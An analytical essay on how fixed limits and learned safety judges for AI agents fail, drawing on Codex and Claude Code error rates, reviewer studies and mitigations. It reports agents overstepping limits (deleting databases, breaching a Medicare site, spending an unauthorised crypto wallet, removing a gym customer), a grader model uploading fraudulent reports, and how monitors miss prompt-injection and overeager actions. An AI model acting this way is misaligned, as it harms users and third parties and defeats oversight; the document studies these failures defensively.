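In Codex, the learned judge decides whether the agent may go beyond the limit, whereas the cap in the chemical plant rules out a reaction whatever the harm model estimates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. It asked to go outside for the other 720, and the judge approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and it stopped and asked the user after the other three.

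A single wrong rating can therefore defeat both safeguards. If the judge underrates the risk of a command that would delete a database outside the sandbox, the limit is lifted and the command runs. The plant would have the same weakness if its harm model could raise the cap whenever it rated a reaction as safe.

Actions inside the sandbox may get no review. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists among its limits that the judge evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. If the clinic kept its allergy file in a folder that the agent could edit, the agent could delete the file without review. Claude Code also lets its agent edit files within a project without consulting the judge, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes. This is sensible for code, but many clinics don't store their records that way.

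These permissions depend on where an action takes place, whereas impact measures in the research sense depend on how much the action changes. Under Codex's default settings, the agent needs approval to fetch an ordinary web page but not to wipe a year's work from a folder it can edit. An impact measure should rate the deletion as the higher-impact action. The products can therefore show how a fixed limit and a learned judge work together, but not whether AUP or relative reachability would detect a catastrophe.

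People also loosen fixed limits when they get tired of interruptions, and a limit they have turned off no longer bounds the worst case. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these were broad enough to allow almost anything.

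### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company tested a classifier that runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and decides whether to block an action before it happens. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second stage reasons more carefully about the actions the first has flagged and can let them through.

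To count mistaken blocks, Anthropic took 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. To count misses, it collected 52 real cases of overeager behavior, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

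| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 mistaken blocks in every 10,000 actions, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. A designer who cared only about preventing harm would leave it out. Anthropic included it because an agent that stops every few minutes is not very useful, and people who lose patience may switch the judge off.

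The 17 percent figure amounts to only about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be from 9 to 30 percent. The test set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. This error is different from rating a serious harm as small, so a harm model that ranked every harm perfectly could still allow a disaster if it misclassified the user's words as accepting the risk.

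Anthropic tried to keep the agent from influencing the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a file is disposable therefore can't pass on its reasoning. The classifier did worse on the overeager cases when it also received the explanations and tool results. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed even fewer harmful actions, but it blocked things that people had plainly asked for.

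This is a practical way to reduce common-cause failures. The drawback is that if the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

### Harms that OpenAI's judge considered too small to block

OpenAI tested its judge mostly on artificial cases, because its employees' ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the judge refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It approved 99.1 percent of the real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9 percent is a rough estimate of how often the judge blocks harmless actions, but some of those refusals may have been right, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't.

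In another test, the agent had come across malicious instructions, such as text hidden in a web page. The judge refused 99.3 percent of the resulting attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2 percent. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the judge mostly allowed the additional cases because it classed them as not serious enough to refuse, and the researchers often agreed.

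A learned layer should work this way if the work is divided correctly between it and the coarse limit, because it refuses only when the harm matters. But "often" implies that the judge considered some deletions minor when the researchers did not. The overall percentage doesn't distinguish a deleted scratch file from a deleted allergy file, so it can't show how much damage those disagreements would do.

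### How people compare

A miss rate of 17 percent looks less alarming when compared with that of the people the judge replaces. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks in which Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

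The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But Anthropic found that real users approve 97 percent of permission requests, so they probably don't read each one closely either.

The study's figures also allow a rough test of whether people and the classifier fail independently. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those commands, but they caught 6. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. In this study, then, human review would have added less than half the protection that independence predicts. This shows that two very different checks can fail on the same cases, though it doesn't tell us how a value-free limit would fare beside the same classifier.

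Anthropic also studied harm in real use by having a model rate the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A 0 meant fully reversible harm, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a database that a business depends on, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

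The comparison favors auto mode, but probably by less than it appears. Users choose their own settings and may do riskier work under one setting than the other. The rater, like the classifier, was a model. If both tend to underrate the same harms, the rater will miss more of the harms that got past the classifier than of those that got past a person. Because all these sessions had already raised an alarm, 2.4 percent is not the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

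### Different tests, different answers

The results also vary widely with the choice of test. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier at first missed 12 percent of the attacks. Anthropic then gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and the miss rate fell to 7 percent. At least some of the original errors therefore came from missing information.

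Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions in an outside test with 128 scenarios, far above the 17 percent figure. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, and Anthropic's own analysis found most of the misses in such cases. The test reveals little about ordinary work, but it suggests that the 17 percent figure can't be used to predict the miss rate in the hardest cases.

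Safety tests of the agents themselves also disagree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through four safety tests and compared the rankings in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Agreement among the four tests was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A developer could make almost any of the models look comparatively safe by choosing the right test.

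The judges' error rates do not apply to an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent might make a request that looks harmless, and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

### A gym class and some lost databases

The size of a mistake is easier to see in individual incidents than in error rates, which measure only how often mistakes happen. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal.

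The assistant evidently had access to other customers' places, so no fixed limit stopped it. It behaved as if those places had no value, like the robot that knocks over the vase. The harm was small, and the gym's staff could presumably put the customer back on the list, so it was an everyday harm even though the agent itself could not undo it. Relative reachability, which counts only what the agent can still bring about, might well have treated the removal as permanent.

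Lost data can be much more serious. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents, and AI writes some of the monitor's text. One such entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes how GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files and entire working databases without their consent. It attributes the deletions to the model misreading instructions and permissions. The permissions people had actually set must have allowed the deletions, or the model could not have carried them out.

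A business with a backup from that morning would lose a few hours of work, while one without a backup might not recover. The monitor classifies the event as an "AI incident", meaning that harm occurred, and would use the same label in either case. A harm model trained on labels like this would learn that deleting databases is bad, but it would not learn to tell which deletions are ruinous.

### The Medicare breach

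In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

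The fixed limits were loose enough that the agent could reach live websites, and no judge stopped it. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of training and test runs, and had recorded it by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

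The direct damage was slight. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Staff could remove the test file, but nobody can make exposed information private again. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the information taken has since become public.

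OpenAI and the Australian government reacted to the breach very differently. OpenAI reported it as a security vulnerability by emailing an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for about a day and a half. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive to express "extreme concern", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). In November, Albanese described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

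Albanese's two judgments are consistent because one is about how much damage the agent did and the other is about what it was willing to do and might do elsewhere. A harm model trained on the first kind of judgment would rate the breach near the bottom of the scale, and one trained on the second kind would rate it near the top. Designers therefore have to decide what raters should measure before even accurate ratings can show which harms are small.

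### Agents that raised the ethical question themselves

OpenAI's records of two other cases include the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Forlini describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The agent wrote several times in its notes about whether this was ethical, but it continued. A second model, used to grade the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behavior. OpenAI later classified the incident as "critical".

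The other agent belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family. During a test, it paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. In its notes, it questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this about three months later.

In both cases the agent had noticed a possible wrong before committing it, so better detection alone would not have helped. The wallet case looks more like a rating error, since the agent rationalized treating someone's money as worthless to its owner. In the hospital case, the grader's inconsistency matters more, because training can reinforce a violation that the grader rewards.

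Graders can also misbehave. In the most recent incident on OpenAI's list, from October 6, a model that was supposed to evaluate other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Why the incidents can't settle the matter

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of which took place in May or June and came to light months later. The list omits harms that nobody has noticed and most of the occasions when a safeguard worked. Companies also choose which successes to describe. Anthropic says auto mode blocked an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and destroy training jobs on hundreds of chips. That is good evidence that a learned judge can stop a serious harm, but we can't tell from either company's examples how often one fails to do so.

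The incidents also fall well short of a catastrophe. Even the top level of Anthropic's severity scale, which includes the leak of a company's entire source code, covers damage that society as a whole would easily survive. Under the division of labor, people are expected to absorb the harm when a learned model is wrong, because a coarse limit prevents anything worse. People did absorb the harm in the gym and Medicare cases, but there is little sign that a limit prevented anything worse. The Medicare agent was looking for spending figures and probably had no reason to delete anything, but an agent with a different task might have had one.

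## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong rating

Designers can't rule out wrong ratings, but they can reduce the chance that a single one leads to disaster. The chemical plant's reaction D is a useful test case because the harm model rates it at 1 although its true harm is 60, and its 15 tons of waste stay under the 20-ton cap. Deleting the clinic's allergy file is a harder case because it has almost no measurable impact.

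### Acting on a cautious estimate of harm

If a harm model gives a range instead of a single number, the agent can act on the top of the range, which adds a margin to the estimated harm. The table shows how different margins change each plan's score, which is its reward minus both its estimated harm and the margin.

| Margin | A | B | D | Idle | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 11 | 0 | D |
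| 9 on D only | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 9 on every reaction | −5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | D |

A margin of 9 on D falls far short of its true harm, but it is enough to put D behind B, because D's margin only has to exceed B's by more than 2. Adding the same margin to every reaction would leave D ahead, so caution helps only if the model's rating of D is more uncertain than its rating of B.

Many harm models don't measure their uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that the usual training on comparisons produces only a score. Developers can train several models and use their disagreement as the margin. But if none of the models can distinguish D's poison from ordinary waste, they may all rate D near 1, and the margin will be close to 0. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. Larger models brought diminishing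 returns, which the paper attributed to overconfidence.

Another approach is to penalize unfamiliar options. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. They tested this on school math problems, with the reward model picking one of up to 512 candidate answers. Without the correction, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 candidates, as the search found more answers that the reward model overrated. With the correction, accuracy was 81.1 percent at 512. A network that predicted random features instead helped much less, reaching 74.9 percent at best.

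The results were different on a set of unfamiliar reasoning tasks. With 512 candidates, the answers the reward model rated highest were right 1.7 percent of the time, and the correction raised this to 11 percent. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer raised it to 22.1 percent. In the plant, this would mean staying with reactions that engineers know well, so the agent would also pass over harmless new ones.

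Cautious estimates can also help decide whether to release a model at all. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, calculate an upper bound on the average harm score of a language model's answers to a separate set of prompts:

average score + t · (standard deviation / √n).

Here n is the number of answers, and t depends on how confident the developers want to be. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, it never returned an unsafe model, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent.

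This margin accounts for sampling error, but not for errors in the scores themselves. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the margin at 90 percent confidence is about 0.26 with 100 answers and 0.04 with 4,000. If errors in the scores make the average wrong, more testing would make developers more certain of that wrong average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids a learned reward model by estimating safety margins from people's direct judgments of harmlessness, but they still have to recognize the harm.

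A margin set with good information narrows the gap between the layers, meaning the harms that are too serious to count as everyday but that the coarse limit still allows. It doesn't change the cap, so it doesn't make the layers more dependent on each other. Basing the margin on impact does make them more dependent. At 0.6 units per ton, D's margin is 9 and B's is 4.8, and B wins with a score of 4.2, but a faulty scale that underreported the waste would weaken both layers.

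### Treating high impact as a reason to ask

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the designer could treat a high impact reading as a prompt to give feedback, rather than as a reason to reduce the agent's reward. They think this could help most when the task reward and the impact penalty conflict.

In the plant, an alarm at 10 tons would stop D until an engineer had looked at it. Designers can set an alarm well below the cap, because a false alarm means an engineer has to answer a question, but it doesn't rule out a useful plan. A cap of 5 tons would rule out the harmless reaction B, whereas with an alarm at 5 tons the engineer could approve B and refuse D.

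The alarm helps with harms that have a fairly large impact, but not with the allergy file. It also makes the layers more dependent on each other if the engineer sees the harm model's rating, because the engineer may approve D just because its estimated harm is 1. The question to the engineer should therefore describe the waste and leave out the rating.

### How many questions can people answer well?

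Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and they missed more as a session went on. Asking people fewer questions would help, but the testers did poorly even early on. The kind of question may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command or take another single action. Users may read plans more carefully, though they probably also reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

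Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the report's contents came from. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to make 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

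| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers who saw either of the last two displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

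Reviewing agents' requests carefully takes time. OpenAI's coding agents asked to leave their sandbox 720 times in 10,000 actions, and a person who spent 33 seconds on each request would need more than six and a half hours to review them all. People who face too many questions may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

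Writing rules in advance saves people from answering each question, but it may protect them less. In an early sample of 94 people, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people when an action came up, although only 16 participants wrote rules. People who were asked at the time still approved about 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. None of these studies establishes a safe number of questions, but together they favor asking a few detailed questions over dozens of brief ones.

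### Preferring actions that people can undo

The clinic's agent could move the allergy file to an archive instead of deleting it, or the system could keep deleted files for 30 days. A wrong rating then does no lasting damage if someone notices in time. If staff open the file at random moments, once a week on average, the chance that nobody opens it within 30 days is about 1 percent. If they open it once a year on average, the chance is 92 percent. A delay therefore protects frequently used records much better than rarely used ones.

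A guard can also block irreversible actions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. An expert first lists the possible reversals for every tool and gives each a score from 0 to 1. A reversal that loses a tenth of the value might score 0.9, while an irreversible step scores 0. A sequence of reversals gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the action unless it finds a sequence that scores at least 0.8.

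Six language models were tested with POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. It rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for one small model on the airline tasks, but fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for a larger model on the retail tasks. POLAR blocked 150 of the larger model's attempts to process returns, which customers may well have wanted.

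The gains may not come from the search for reversals. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR count only exact reversals. The airline's tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, but it still raised the reward by 0.087, versus 0.080 for the full system. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead have the system ask a person before it takes actions that may be hard to undo. They count an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They applied this rule and simpler ones to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that completed a successful attack.

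| Rule | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility rule | 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule caught 11 more attacks than asking before any change, with only nine more questions. But it caught all 11 only because it treated web access as a possible way to leak data, so they provide little evidence about the value of checking whether people can undo a change. The burden was also considerable, at about 1.6 questions per harmless run.

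Undoing an action can also do damage. Restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work. In one database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had since added to it, even though the database then looked just as it had at the start. Backups can't undo a disclosure, because people may remember what they read.

Agents can learn to judge whether their actions can be undone. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99 percent fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two test environments, mainly because the agent could roll back its actions. Rollback doesn't help when the harm can't be undone, as when a plant releases poison. In the robot simulations of *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a safety system detected danger accurately and could keep the robot out of avoidable traps, but when a trap was unavoidable, it could only warn people that the robot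 needed help.

Of the remedies so far, only a reversibility check is likely to protect the allergy file, because deleting the only copy is irreversible however the harm model rates it. The check is less useful for choosing between B and D, since the plant can't take back either release. Handwritten rules don't depend on the harm model. But Waghmare and Sufi drafted their classifications with AI help, and when one of them reviewed 148 with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. If one language model both classifies actions and rates harm, its mistakes may affect both safeguards. Like relative reachability, a reversibility check also doesn't count suffering that leaves no permanent change.

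### Limits on totals

A limit on total estimated harm can stop small harms from adding up. If each one-kilogram batch of waste at the plant does 0.1 units of harm, a limit of 50 would stop production after 500 batches, long before the waste reached 20 tons.

If 10,000 agents run one batch each, they need a shared total. Dividing the 50 units equally would give each agent 0.005, too little for one batch. A shared counter would let the first 500 batches go ahead and stop the rest, but someone has to run it, and if it fails, every agent loses its limit at once. The period also matters, because a limit of 50 a month allows 600 a year, which may be too much for a river that recovers slowly.

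In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a limit on the total blocked every attempt to get a payment through by splitting it into small permitted pieces, whereas all such attempts succeeded without that limit.

Harm can also build up over steps that don't involve a quantity, as when the agent copied the invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43 to 5 percent.

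A limit on total estimated harm doesn't correct a wrong rating, because the total includes all the errors of the model that supplies the estimates. It counts each run of D as 1, so a limit of 50 would allow 50 runs and 3,000 units of true harm. A limit of 20 tons a year would allow only one run of D and 60 units of harm, but it would also restrict the plant to two runs of the harmless B. The limit in tons reduces the possible damage from a wrong rating without making the layers more dependent, because it doesn't use the learned ratings.

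### Separate limits for the people hit hardest

A harm of 50 to one patient in a hundred averages 0.5 per patient, so a limit of 1 on average harm would allow it. A limit of 10 on the harm to any one patient would prevent it.

Designers could instead limit the average harm to the worst-affected group, but that average depends on the group's size. In this example, it is 50 for the worst-affected 1 percent of patients and 5 for the worst-affected 10 percent.

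*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a training method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. A clinic would need a similar constraint across patients, with a separate harm estimate for each. This would narrow the gap for harms that fall on a few people, provided the model can identify who is at risk. The coarse limit would remain independent of the model, but the added constraint would rely heavily on the model's estimates for unusual patients, for whom it probably has the least data.

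### Correcting ratings after harm

People can also report harm so that developers can correct the model. In the plant, if a report led to a correction that raised D's rating above 3, the agent would choose B.

The longer people take to notice a wrong rating, the more damage it can do. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. If the plant ran D every day for eight weeks, it would do 3,360 units of harm. A thousand plants using the same harm model could do 60,000 units on the first day.

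Some harms never produce a useful report. If a patient at the clinic dies after taking penicillin, someone has to connect the death with the missing record, which may require a log of what the agent deleted. Even then, the correction protects only future patients, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to make a correction.

Tests let developers correct wrong ratings without real harm. After Anthropic improved Claude Code's judge in response to Apollo Research's attacks, Apollo tried new attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved judge caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those that the old version caught. Developers therefore need to retest old cases after each correction. Tests can also cover disasters that nobody could survive, but only if someone thinks to simulate them.

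Corrections narrow the gap one discovered mistake at a time. If developers use them only to improve the harm model, they don't make the layers more dependent. But if the reports behind those corrections also set the penalty weight, as in Overman and Bayati's method, both layers will miss the same unreported harms. For example, if nobody reports D's poison, the model will keep rating D at 1 while the penalty weight falls.
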